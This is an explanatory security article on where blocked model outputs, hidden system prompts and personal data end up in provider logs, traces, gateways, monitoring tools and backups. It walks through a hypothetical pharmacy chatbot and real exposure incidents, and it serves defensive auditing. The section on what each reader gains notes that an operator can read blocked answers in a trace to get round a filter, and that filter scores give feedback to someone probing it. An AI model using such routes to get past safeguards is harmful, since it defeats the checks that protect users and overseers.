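# Showing blocked model outputs and hidden system prompts to operators and log reviewers: security risks and protections

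## Who can see a blocked output or a hidden prompt

Businesses that build products on AI language models usually add a system prompt and a filter, neither of which their customers see. The system prompt contains instructions, placed before the conversation, for how the model should behave. The filter is software that checks a request or an answer and can block or alter it. When a filter blocks an answer, the customer receives a short standard message instead, but the answer often remains in a log or on a review screen, next to the system prompt. A blocked output is text that the model produced and a filter withheld, wholly or in part.

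Who can read that text depends on which company holds the record and on how much the model had written when the filter acted.

### The people involved

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, names three parties: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), and the end users. The same division holds across the industry. A provider runs the model and its built-in safety filters. An operator is the business or developer that configures the model for its own product, usually by writing a system prompt. The end user types requests into that product. Stored conversations add a fourth role, the reviewer, who works for the provider, the operator or a contractor and reads the logs to check for abuse or problems with safety or quality.

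Prompts can be hidden at more than one level. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, separates system messages, which OpenAI adds, from developer messages, which the operator writes. Most people mean the developer message when they say "system prompt". End users typically see their own messages, the model's replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools, and they may not know that anything else exists. OpenAI may also insert system messages without the operator knowing what they contain or even that they exist, so an operator's log may not be a full record of what the model received.

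Much of the text in AI providers' own system prompts is mundane. Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, quotes an instruction in Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt to leave out bullet points and bold type when a person asks for minimal formatting. Anthropic publishes such prompts, and other labs keep theirs private. But an operator's system prompt may contain business rules or more sensitive information.

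### One request, from question to log entry

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website. The chain is the operator, and it rents the model from a provider. A customer asks the chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together.

The chain's software adds text to the customer's question before sending it to the model. The system prompt comes first, with instructions to discuss only medicines the chain sells and to send dosing questions to a pharmacist. After it come the earlier conversation, leaflets from a database, and descriptions of any tools the model may use, such as a stock lookup, in that order. The hidden context is everything in this bundle that the customer does not see.

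The input filter comes next. In its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the model's answer through classification models, which sort text into categories of harm. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers something similar for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of filter. Four look for harmful content such as violence, topics the operator has ruled out, exact words such as a competitor's name, and personal data. The other two test whether an answer is accurate. An operator can have the filter check only what the user typed and skip the system instructions, search results and conversation history. A pharmacy that chose this setting would be storing hidden context that its input filter had never checked.

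If the request passes, the model runs. Some models write reasoning text before answering, which a provider may show, summarise or encrypt. OpenAI gives operators and end users at most a summary, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the reasoning may include content it would not want in an answer, such as reasoning about replies that would break OpenAI's rules.

The output filter then checks the answer. On Bedrock, it can pass the answer unchanged, mask sensitive details, or replace the whole answer with a message the operator wrote in advance, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. AWS excludes reasoning text from these checks.

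A log entry is most useful as a trace, a structured record of how the system handled one request, including which filter acted and why. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a sample of the record that an operator receives when a filter blocks an answer as dangerous content. The record gives the dangerous-content category a probability score of about 0.95 and a severity score of about 0.43, flags that category as the cause of the block, and lists lower scores for hate speech, harassment and sexual content. It does not contain the answer, because Google's filter clears the field that would have held it. Such a record is fairly harmless to share, but it does not show what Google keeps or what the operator's other software has copied.

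Products that use agents (models that work through a task in several steps, often with tools) have gaps in this sequence. OpenAI warns in *Guardrails and human review* that its toolkit runs the input filter only for the first agent in a chain and the output filter only for the agent that produces the final answer. Operators can attach separate filters to individual tools. Without them, whatever the middle agents write can reach a trace unchecked.

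### Four events that look alike

To the pharmacy's customer, four different events can look much the same: the chatbot declines to help. They leave very different things behind.

| Event | What the model wrote | Text withheld from the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the request before the model answers | Nothing | None |
| Filter blocks the answer after the model has written it | A whole answer | All of it |
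| Filter cuts the answer off partway | Part of an answer | Some or all of that part |
| Model refuses in its own words | A refusal | None |

The top row has an exception in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, where the input filter and the model start at the same time by default to save the user a wait. On Bedrock, by contrast, when the input filter blocks a request, AWS discards the model's run and charges only for the filter's check. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the model may already have consumed tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or run tools by the time the filter blocks the request. A blocked request can therefore leave behind the start of an answer or a completed action. Operators can switch to running the filter first, but the customer's own message may still be in the log, and at a pharmacy that message could well describe an illness.

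When a filter blocks a finished answer, the text existed at least briefly. AWS's billing is decent evidence of this, since AWS charges for the answer that the model generated before the filter checked it. Usage figures are less reliable elsewhere. Google's sample record of a blocked answer shows 38 tokens in the prompt and 38 in total, so an auditor who looked for blocked outputs by counting output tokens would conclude that the model had written nothing, although the filter had plainly scored something. Whether a copy of the text is kept depends on what each party logs, and some products do store it.

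Cut-off answers are the most complicated case because many chatbots stream their answers, sending them to the screen piece by piece. AWS offers two streaming modes, described in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the default mode, the filter checks each piece before the user sees it, which adds delay. In the asynchronous mode, each piece goes to the user at once while the filter checks it in the background, so inappropriate text can appear on the screen before the filter blocks the rest. This mode also doesn't support masking personal data. A reviewer who opens the record of a cut-off answer can't assume that the customer never saw the text in it.

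Anthropic's filters can also block a response before any output or partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells operators to treat a partial answer as incomplete and discard it, but their software has already received whatever was streamed, and discarding it is up to them. Operators can also set up a fallback, a second model that takes over a blocked request. If the first model was streaming, the second continues from the text already written, so the fragment becomes the opening of the delivered answer. If the first model wasn't streaming, Anthropic leaves the fragment out of the response, and only its token count appears in the usage record.

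A refusal that the model writes itself seems the safest of the four, since no filter acted and the customer read the whole reply. It could still expose dangerous material to a reviewer if the log stores the model's reasoning. A model may work through a dangerous answer before deciding not to give it, which is part of OpenAI's case for hiding the reasoning. The log could then contain what the model declined to provide, with no flag to warn the reviewer. How often this happens will differ between models.

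Providers' labels do not sort these events reliably. When Anthropic's filter intervenes, the response has the stop reason "refusal", while a refusal in the model's own words comes back as ordinary text, according to *Handle streaming refusals*. The filter's refusal also arrives as a successful response, so an operator who watches only error rates will miss it. Microsoft returns either an error or a response with the finish reason "content_filter". In Google's Gemini API, a block is an error. Google uses the code "safety" for both blocked requests and blocked answers, according to *Safety settings*, though a few other codes, such as "jailbreak", apply only to requests. The number of "safety" errors is therefore only an upper limit on the number of blocked outputs among them, which may be much lower.

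### Why people read blocked material

The simplest way to keep blocked text from staff would be to delete it on the spot. Operators and providers have reasons not to.

Filters make mistakes, and finding them can require reading the blocked text. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* describes a chatbot with a French instruction to ask each new user whether they preferred formal or informal address. The instruction led Microsoft's filter to block the response as sexual content of medium severity. This is one developer's complaint and doesn't show how common such errors are, but the category label alone would have misled anyone looking for the fault, and they would have needed the actual sentence to see that the filter was wrong. Anthropic also warns that harmless cybersecurity work, life science and machine learning research can all trigger its filters.

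People investigating abuse also need to see the text. When Microsoft confirms that a customer of its Azure OpenAI service has passed a threshold of abusive behaviour, it emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, typically allows a chance to explain or fix the problem. A customer that does neither may lose access. A reviewer probably could not judge such an explanation, or an appeal against a suspension, from only a category name and a score.

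Blocked answers are also useful for audits. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, and the updates apply automatically, so a filter may behave differently months after an operator tested it. AWS recommends continued testing. Real blocked answers from the operator's own product are among the best test material, if the operator has kept some. People disagree about whether operators should see the text of blocked answers or only the provider should.

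### The stored copy

The central problem is that a filter withholds text only from people who cannot read the stored copy. Anyone with access to that copy can still read the text, even though it is labeled as blocked.

The pharmacy chain and its figures are invented to illustrate scale. Its chatbot handles 1,000,000 requests a month. Filters block 4,000 of the model's outputs, or 0.4 percent, and 200 of those contain dangerous text, such as instructions for misusing a medicine. The 4,000 excludes requests that the input filter stopped before the model wrote anything. Forty staff members have access to the logs, and the chain keeps each record for 90 days.

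Once the chatbot has been running for 90 days, the logs hold roughly 12,000 blocked outputs at any time, about 600 of them dangerous. The filter kept each dangerous output from the one customer whose request produced it, but forty employees can open all 600, as can anyone who gets one of their passwords.

The other 3,800 blocked outputs each month, 95 percent of the total, contain nothing dangerous. Some will be filter errors, like the French instruction about forms of address, and others will contain a customer's private details. The chain's reviewers most need to read the errors to fix the filter, but to find them they must search the same records that hold the 200 dangerous texts.

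## Find every copy of blocked outputs and prompts

The pharmacy chain's logs hold about 12,000 blocked outputs, counting each one once. The same output may also be in the response that the chain's software received, in a monitoring tool, in a backup or in a support ticket. The system prompt is copied far more often, because the chain's software sends it with every request. At 1,000,000 requests a month, a log that keeps full requests for 90 days holds about 3 million copies.

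Most of this depends on settings, and some settings do less than their names suggest. On Bedrock, for example, an operator can turn on masking for personal data and still have customers' names and email addresses in its log.

### How to build the list

An operator can list the copies in five steps:

1. Follow one request from the chat window to the model and back, and write down every piece of software that handles it. Include any gateway, which is a server that passes requests between the operator's product and the model.
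2. Look up the logging settings of each one and note whether logging is on now. The vendor's default is only a first guess, because a colleague may have changed it.
3. Send a marked test request and search for it in every place in the table below.
4. Find out where each copy goes next. Other tools may import the log, backups may include it, and staff may have exported records from it.
5. For every copy, write down what text it contains, who can read it, how long it stays there and the date of the check.

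| Place | What to look for |
|---|---|
| API response | A blocked answer in a debugging field, or the start of an answer that the filter cut off |
| Trace | The words that set off the filter, including personal data |
| Provider log | Full requests and responses, in the operator's cloud account or on the provider's own systems |
| Gateway log | Prompts and answers that the gateway blocked |
| Monitoring tool | Entries that the tool imported from other logs |
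| Error message | The reason for a block, or part of the request |
| Support ticket | Text that staff or software pasted in |
| Backup | Old log files, including some the operator has deleted elsewhere |
| Test set | Real blocked answers that someone saved for testing the filter |

The marked request in step 3 needs two made-up words, such as "quorvane" and "zelbrin". The tester puts "quorvane" in the system prompt of a test copy of the chatbot, sets the output filter to block "zelbrin", and asks the chatbot to join "zel" and "brin" into one word. The request should get past the input filter, because it doesn't contain the whole word, and the output filter should block the answer. Any system where a search then finds "zelbrin" keeps blocked outputs, and any where it finds "quorvane" keeps the system prompt. A fake email address in the same request shows where masking works.

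The test copy has to use the same logging settings as the real chatbot. Even then, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no copies exist. For example, Bedrock delivers logs to file storage as batches of compressed files, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, and an ordinary text search can miss words inside them.

### Amazon Bedrock in detail

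Suppose the pharmacy runs on Bedrock and masks personal data. A customer gives her name and email address and asks about a medicine. The filter blocks the model's answer.

The first copy may be in the response that Bedrock returns to the chain's own server. Bedrock can attach a trace to its response, but only if the operator's software requests one. AWS's *Test your guardrail* explains that, with the trace on, the response includes a field named "modelOutput" that contains the answer the filter blocked. The customer is supposed to see only the standard message. But if the server saves whole responses in its application log, it saves the blocked answer too, and if it forwards them unedited to the customer's browser, the customer can find the answer there. If the response is streamed, the trace arrives with the last piece.

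For each piece of personal data the filter finds, the trace also gives its type, such as a name, and a "match" field containing the original value, even when the filter masked that value in the answer. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information) describes this as deliberate, so that the operator's software can act on the finding. The filter can also detect passwords, card numbers and secret keys for AWS accounts, so a store of old traces can also hold these secrets, each labelled by type. If an operator sets the filter to detect personal data but take no action, the trace still reports what it found, so counting only blocks and masks would miss those records.

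An auditor can use two character counts in the trace, one for the text the filter checked and one for the whole text. If the counts differ, some text went through unchecked.

The largest store is usually the invocation log, Bedrock's record of calls to its models. It is off by default, but once an operator turns it on, it can collect the full request, including the system prompt, and the full response for every supported call in that account and Region (one of AWS's geographic areas). AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that all blocked content appears in this log as plain text, and suggests that operators who don't want this turn the log off.

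In practice the log is often on, I would guess, and at least one security tool pushes operators that way.

Prowler, which checks cloud accounts for weak settings, recommends turning on invocation logging because without it an operator may not notice stolen credentials or attempts to bypass the filters. A chain that follows its security checklist will probably have the log, whatever AWS's default is.

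AWS applies masking only to the text that goes into and comes out of the model, not to this log. The model may receive "{NAME}" and "{EMAIL}" in place of the customer's details, but the log's input field always contains her original request. AWS offers a separate feature for masking stored logs.

The same filter also skips three kinds of text in products that use tools:

- what the model writes when it calls a tool
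- what the tool sends back
- the operator's descriptions of its tools

AWS gives the example of a model that passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, and the address reaches the file unmasked. If the pharmacy's chatbot could look up past orders, each lookup could put a customer's medicines into the next request, and so into the log, without the filter checking for personal data.

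The log records the response body, so if a model returns its reasoning with the answer, the log probably contains the reasoning too. Bedrock's content filters skip reasoning text, so no filter result marks the entries where the reasoning contains something dangerous.

Each entry identifies the account role that made the call. For a public chatbot, this is normally the chain's server, not the customer. But operators can add their own tags to requests, and a chain that uses customer numbers as tags links each blocked answer to a person.

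Bedrock can send the log to CloudWatch Logs (AWS's log search service), S3 (its file storage), or both. Using both makes two copies of nearly everything. Requests or responses larger than 100 KB don't fit in the log entry, but Bedrock can store them as separate files in S3 and put a reference in the entry. A long conversation with several medicine leaflets attached could exceed that limit. If the chain restricts access to CloudWatch but not to the S3 files, the restriction won't cover its longest conversations.

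The log also misses calls made through an AWS address called "bedrock-mantle", because it covers only those made through "bedrock-runtime". A chain that uses two Regions has two logging configurations to check. AWS describes no automatic 90-day limit, so the pharmacy would have to set its own expiry rule.

### Gateways and separate filters

A company that turns off Bedrock's log can still store every blocked answer if its gateway keeps its own log. Kong, which makes gateway software, has a plugin that sends text to Bedrock's filters for checking. Since version 3.14, the plugin has had a setting called "log_blocked_content". Kong's *Log blocked request and response content* explains that when this setting is on, the gateway writes the original blocked prompt to one log field and the blocked answer to another. The operator also needs a logging plugin, which determines where the text ends up,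 such as in a file or on another server.

The setting appears to be off by default, since Kong's *AI Lakera Guard*, which covers a similar plugin for a different filter, tells operators to enable it if they want the raw text. An operator can apply the Bedrock plugin to the whole gateway or to a single service, route, customer or group of customers, and the setting can differ for each. An auditor who checks only the gateway-wide configuration could therefore miss a route where the setting is on.

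An empty answer field in Kong's log also doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers were safe. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails*, the plugin checks only requests by default, so the gateway has no blocked answers to log even if the model is writing dangerous text. Another setting lets the operator send AWS either only what the user typed or the full exchange, including the system prompt, for checking.

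Google Cloud's Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers, keeps audit logs that record who called the service and when, but not the text of prompts or answers. Its platform logs contain the full text. Operators turn on platform logs in a template (a saved set of filter settings) or in floor settings (minimum settings for the whole project).

The platform logs are much broader than Kong's. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* states that they record every request, whether or not a filter matched. The pharmacy would store all 1,000,000 conversations a month to see 4,000 blocked answers, and anyone with permission to view logs could read those conversations. Google recommends against using the platform logs in production, or with sensitive data, unless the operator sends them to a store with tight access controls. This advice seems right, given how many engineers in a typical company can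 view logs.

Google may split a large request across several log entries, so deleting the entry that contains a dangerous phrase may leave the rest of the answer behind. A record that doesn't name anyone may still be easy to trace to a person. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* describes how to start from a trace or a filter record in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, and find the user's identity in other logs.

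### Text that arrives before the block

When Claude's filter cuts off a streamed answer, the operator's software has already received part of it. How the software should handle that part depends on whether the operator uses a fallback model.

If an operator has no fallback, Anthropic tells it to remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the conversation. An operator that does this stops sending the fragment, but its logs may still contain it.

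With Anthropic's own fallback feature, the fragment stays in the conversation, and the operator sends it back to Claude in the history with each new question. If the customer asks five more questions, a log of full requests gains five more copies. The second model receives only the first model's text. The first model's reasoning and tool calls remain in the response that the operator received, and Anthropic tells operators to leave the reasoning and most unfinished tool calls out of the next request.

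Operators can also write their own retry code, which sends the same request to a different model. That puts the system prompt and the customer's question in the logs twice. Refusals also occur in batch jobs, where an operator submits many requests at once and collects the results later. Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded", so a search for failed items will not find it.

Anthropic's fallback feature records which model answered so that it can send later questions straight to the second model. Anthropic stores this record for about an hour with a hash of the conversation (a short code calculated from the text), but does not store the messages themselves.

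Azure OpenAI has the same two streaming modes as Bedrock. If the filter finds a problem in asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text (*Content streaming*).

In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model starts to write them. The filter for copyrighted text then stops the stream and marks characters 65 to 1,056, nearly 1,000 characters that the user had already received. Microsoft recommends that operators using this mode have their software remove such text from the screen, but this doesn't delete copies in the server's log. The character positions are worth keeping because they help a reviewer work out which passage the user received.

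In a November 2023 post, Microsoft limited asynchronous mode to customers who had applied and been approved. It is now open to all customers, and anyone with permission to edit an operator's filter settings can turn it on.

### What Azure's logs contain

Sources disagree about whether Azure OpenAI's request log contains the text of prompts and outputs. *Azure OpenAI Integration*, by Elastic, a company that makes log search software, shows a sample entry from April 2024 that gives the lengths of the request and response but not their text. In another description of the same log, Elastic says explicitly that the log does not record prompts or outputs. But an answer in *How do I see the logs of my model calls*, on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, claims that the log has one field for the prompt and another for the model's answer.

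Elastic's account looks more likely because it includes a sample log entry, while the other account is an unsupported description. The sample is not conclusive, because it records the creation of a conversation thread, which may not have involved a prompt, and Microsoft may have changed the log since 2024. An operator on Azure should run the marked test before relying on either account.

According to Packt's *Unlocking Creativity with Azure OpenAI*, Azure collects this type of log only after the operator creates a diagnostic setting and chooses where to send the data. Operators can also get the full text by putting Azure's API Management service in front of the model. Elastic can then collect the text of requests and responses along with the filter's results. An auditor should therefore check API Management even if the model's own log contains no text.

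Staff who only follow trends may not need any of this text. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*, from 2024, describes a dashboard that shows the number of blocked requests, the block rate, and the category and severity of harm. The dashboard also counts users who show a pattern of abuse. One chart includes content the filter flagged but did not block, so that chart's totals can exceed the number of blocks.

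### Copies outside the main logs

Text most often leaves its original log through monitoring tools. AWS lets operators stream CloudWatch entries to other services in real time and load the S3 files into search software. LangSmith and Langfuse, two tools for monitoring AI applications, exist largely to record what a model received and wrote. Operators should assume that such a tool has the system prompt and any blocked text that reached their software, until a test with marked text shows otherwise. OpenAI's API logs and any system built on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces, need the same test. Where log entries can be sent also depends on the plugin. Kong's plugin for the Lakera filter can send them to a file or another server but doesn't support OpenTelemetry.

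Someone should also check where the logs are going now. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a rule for detecting attacks, covers intruders who redirect Bedrock's logs to a destination they choose, and advises treating everything sent there as exposed. AWS limits this attack by accepting only destinations in the same account and Region, but an intruder who can change the setting may also be able to read the new destination.

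Error messages usually contain less than other copies. When Claude's filter blocks a request, the response names a policy category and gives a short explanation. In Anthropic's sample, the explanation is a general sentence about cyber harm and includes nothing from the request. By default, Kong's Lakera plugin doesn't tell the user why it blocked a request, but it always logs the reason for administrators. One setting adds a breakdown of the filter's findings to the user's error message. The operator's own error-tracking software deserves more attention because some providers return a block as an error, and the software may save the failed request, including the system prompt, to help an engineer reproduce the fault.

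Support tickets collect text from both people and software. A pharmacist reporting a strange refusal may paste the whole conversation into a ticket, where staff without access to the logs can read it. ServiceNow, which makes help desk software, has a tool called Now Assist Guardian that checks the text its AI features handle. A ServiceNow training video shows an administrator setting the tool to block a response and log the output. Anyone auditing a help desk should check for this setting as well as for pasted text.

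Backups and test sets tend to last longest. Bhatnagar's *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation* recommends S3 for copying log data across AWS Regions. That protects the log against loss, but deleting the original after 90 days may leave the copy in the second Region. A test set may have no expiry date. If one of the pharmacy's engineers saved 500 randomly chosen blocked outputs to test a new filter, about 25 of them would be dangerous, and they would still be in that file after the logs expired.

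If the chain sends Bedrock's log to both CloudWatch and S3 and imports it into one monitoring tool, its 12,000 blocked outputs become 36,000 copies, about 1,800 of them dangerous. Backups, tickets and test sets add more.

### Defaults by product

The table gives the state of each product on the date shown. A blank cell means that the point is unconfirmed.

| Product and record | What it contains | Default | Who can read it | Date |
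|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock invocation log | Full requests and responses, with blocked text and unmasked input | Off | Staff with access to the CloudWatch log or S3 files | October 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock trace | The blocked answer and the original personal data | Off | The operator's software, and anyone who can read what it saves | October 2026 |
| Claude streaming response | Text sent before the block | Present whenever a block interrupts a stream | The operator's software, and the end user if it passes the text on | October 2026 |
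| Azure OpenAI request log | Lengths of request and response; accounts differ on the text | Off until the operator creates a diagnostic setting | | April 2024 |
| Azure OpenAI asynchronous stream | Text sent before the filter acts | Off | The operator's software and the end user | |
| Azure OpenAI safety dashboard | Counts, categories and severities | Available for deployments with a content filter | Staff who can sign in to the Azure OpenAI resource | 2024 |
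| Model Armor platform log | Full prompts and answers, whether or not a filter matched | Off | Anyone with permission to view logs | October 2026 |
| Model Armor audit log | Caller, time and status, without the text | On for changes to templates; other records often need turning on | Staff with special permissions | October 2026 |
| Kong log with "log_blocked_content" | Blocked prompts and, if the gateway checks answers, blocked answers | Off | Anyone who can read the logging plugin's output | October 2026 |
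| ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian | Blocked output, if an administrator chooses to log it | | | |

The dates matter because vendors rewrite their documentation. According to Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Microsoft's privacy page included a commitment in September 2024 to store prompts and answers for no more than 30 days. By February 2025 that sentence was gone, and Simon found no replacement. An operator that had copied "30 days" into its records could not have told whether the figure still applied. Saving a copy of the vendor's page with each entry makes such a change easier to spot at the next check.

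## Judge what harm exposed outputs could do

The harm from a stored copy depends on who reads it and what it contains. Most people who broke into the pharmacy chain's logs would probably care less about the 600 or so dangerous outputs than about the other 11,400, because some of those contain customers' names and illnesses.

### What each reader gains

A blocked answer is of most direct use to an operator who is also the end user. Many providers let anyone with a bank card open an account, so one person can easily be both. If the provider shows operators what its filter blocked, that person can get around the filter by asking a forbidden question and reading the answer in the trace.

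The harm from exposed outputs matters most for filters that the operator can't turn off. On Bedrock, the operator chooses the filter and can set it to report problems without blocking anything, so a trace that contains the blocked answer reveals little that the operator couldn't already get. A provider's built-in filter exists partly to restrain operators, and it can't do that if they can read what it blocks. Google therefore has good reason to clear the answer field after a block, even though honest operators lose a way to find errors.

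The pharmacy chain has no wish to misuse its own chatbot, but any of the forty employees with log access could ask the chatbot a question at home and read the blocked answer at work.

An intruder with stolen cloud credentials may be able to take the whole log at once. The security company XM Cyber found that an intruder can often read the S3 bucket (a storage folder) that holds Bedrock's model logs (The Hacker News, 2026). If they can't, they may try to redirect future logs, though AWS limits where logs can be sent.

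*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a real attack from November 2025. The intruder found working credentials in S3 buckets that the victim had left public, and gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. They then collected CloudWatch logs and data from S3, the two places where Bedrock can store its model invocation log. The victim had turned that log off, so there was probably none to take. The intruder checked this setting before running nine of the victim's models.

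Dangerous instructions in a log are probably worth little to an intruder like this, who can query the models directly while the victim pays. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* warns that intruders can also sell access to the models to others. Customers' details and any passwords in the log are worth more to the intruder.

An intruder can also fill the log with new material. Permiso, another security company, studied several thefts of Bedrock access and found that none of the victims had turned on full logging. It then deliberately leaked one of its own keys with logging on, and attackers were using it within minutes, Krebs on Security (2024) reported. About 40 days later, according to SC Media, they ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days, more than the pharmacy's chatbot handles in that time. Permiso could see from the log that the attacker was running a sexual role-play service, as it described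 in *When AI Gets Hijacked*. After an attack like that, a pharmacy reviewer looking for filter errors could find the log full of strangers' sexual conversations.

Turning logging off isn't an easy answer, though. Permiso's earlier victims had no way to see what the attackers were doing with their accounts.

Azure customers face the same choice. Graeber's *Artificial authentication* shows an Azure OpenAI log entry from October 2024 for an ordinary chat request. The entry gives the lengths of the request and the answer but not their text, which supports Elastic's account of that log over the one on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. An intruder who reached only that log would get no conversations. Graeber also recommends that operators record the text of requests through API Management so that they can investigate a stolen key, but an intruder who reached those records could read the requests.

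Employees with log access could misuse the outputs without breaking in. A curious one might look up a neighbour's questions about medicine, and a malicious one could copy records to sell them or to blackmail customers. The filter's labels make sensitive records easier to find, as in a Bedrock trace from Prowler that labels a customer's full card number. An employee who leaves for a competitor could also take the system prompt and any business rules in it.

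Contractors can gain the same things, and the operator also depends on the security of the company that employs them. Scale AI, which hires people to label and rate data for AI companies, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on a Business Insider investigation, describes 85 documents with thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project material. Anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable, so a stranger could perhaps have changed the contractors' instructions.

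Contractors can be harmed too. Mercor supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a breach at a third party exposed its contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. The company faces at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). If monitoring software takes a screenshot while a reviewer has a blocked output open, it creates another copy that a search of the operator's own logs won't find.

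### Logs that anyone could open

If an operator leaves its log store open to the internet, anyone can read it. This mistake is common in small projects. Researchers scanned apps built with Lovable, a tool that writes software from plain-language requests, and found 34,545 that used the database service Supabase. Of these, 24,664 (71 percent) returned records without a login, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. Some of those records may have been meant to be public, but others included passport numbers and payment details.

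Four exposures since the start of 2025 involved AI conversations.

In January 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a log database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had no password. It contained over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz's researchers didn't know whom to tell, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. DeepSeek locked the database within 30 minutes, and there is no evidence that anyone else had found it, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*.

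Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, stored conversations in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. A misconfigured setting let anyone register as an authorised user and read other people's data. A researcher who goes by Harry could see 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or how to make methamphetamine.

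The figures for this leak vary. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives over 406 million records from more than 18 million users. If one message produced several records, that could explain the higher record count but not the lower user count. Harry's count seems better to use because he examined a sample of a million messages himself, while the OECD summary is AI-generated. The app's developer, Codeway, fixed the fault in all its products within hours of hearing from Harry on 20 January 2026, according to Хакер's Russian-language report *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026). Harry found the same fault in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned.

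The third exposure involved a web console much like the screens that reviewers use. Bondu sells stuffed toys that talk to children through an AI model. Anyone with a Google account could log in to its console, and two researchers who did found more than 50,000 chat logs, along with children's names, birth dates and family details. Bondu closed the console quickly and says it found no sign of misuse by anyone else, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that the transcripts covered virtually every child who had used the toy.

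The most recent is 302.ai, a company that passes its customers' requests on to many AI models. It left 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs, in a public Azure storage bucket. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that researchers found the bucket on 2 August 2026 and contacted the company on 11 August, but didn't see it closed until 8 September. Some of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai. An operator that sends requests through such a service should count whatever the service stores among its own copies of the data.

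Nobody is known to have found blocked outputs in any of the four. That is weak evidence that there were none, because researchers usually look at no more than they need to prove a fault. Wiz, for example, avoided intrusive searches. DeepSeek's database seems the most likely to have contained some, since it held internal logs from the company that runs the model. Chat & Ask AI's database held users' chat histories, which would contain a blocked answer only if some of the text had reached the app before the block.

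Researchers found and reported all four of these stores. Criminals who find one have no reason to announce it, so the real number of exposures is almost certainly higher.

### What the text itself can do

Most safety filters exist mainly to block dangerous technical instructions, but the harm these instructions can do from a log varies a lot. They add risk if a reader wants to hurt someone and couldn't easily have got the same help elsewhere. A vague answer, or one that repeats the warnings on a medicine's packaging, adds little risk. A precise answer can do harm for as long as anyone has a copy, even after the log is deleted. Inaccurate instructions can also be dangerous, because a wrong dose can hurt a person who trusts it.

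Illegal sexual material is different because viewing or copying it harms the people it shows, whatever the viewer does next. The law also limits who may handle images of child sexual abuse, even for review. Reviewers can't identify illegal material from a filter's "sexual" label alone, because the label can also cover consensual fiction about adults, and Microsoft's filter once applied it to a French question about polite forms of address.

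Exposing personal data harms a particular person, and the data takes little skill to misuse. A criminal who knows which medicine a customer takes can write a convincing fake email from her pharmacy. The customer can't change her medical history the way she could change a leaked password. This harm also grows more clearly with the size of a leak than other kinds do, because each record may affect someone new.

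Merely offensive text, such as insults or crude jokes, does little damage outside the review team. A leaked screenshot of a chatbot swearing at a customer could embarrass the company, but nobody could use the text to hurt someone.

A wrongly blocked answer carries little of this risk. The customer would have seen it if the filter had worked properly, so a leak reveals nothing the filter was meant to withhold. For example, instructions for dressing a knife wound don't become dangerous because a filter labeled them "violence". A wrongly blocked answer can still contain personal data, as any conversation can.

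### What filter scores reveal

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows how an honest operator uses the categories and confidence levels in a trace. In detect mode, Bedrock's filter reports what it detects but takes no action. AWS's sample trace shows violence detected with low confidence by a filter set to high strength. At that strength, the filter blocks even text it flags as harmful with low confidence.

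Suppose the pharmacy chain sees this result for its advice on knife wounds. It can lower the strength to medium, run the same text again, and turn blocking back on once the result looks right. Without the category and the confidence, its engineers would know only that the answer had disappeared and would have to guess which setting was to blame. (They do have to remember the last step. A public chatbot left in detect mode records every problem and blocks none of them.)

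Someone probing the filter can learn from the same details. A standard message shows only that the filter blocked something. A category also shows which rule applied, and a score shows whether one attempt came closer to passing than another. More precise scores give more feedback, but it is unclear how much this helps in practice.

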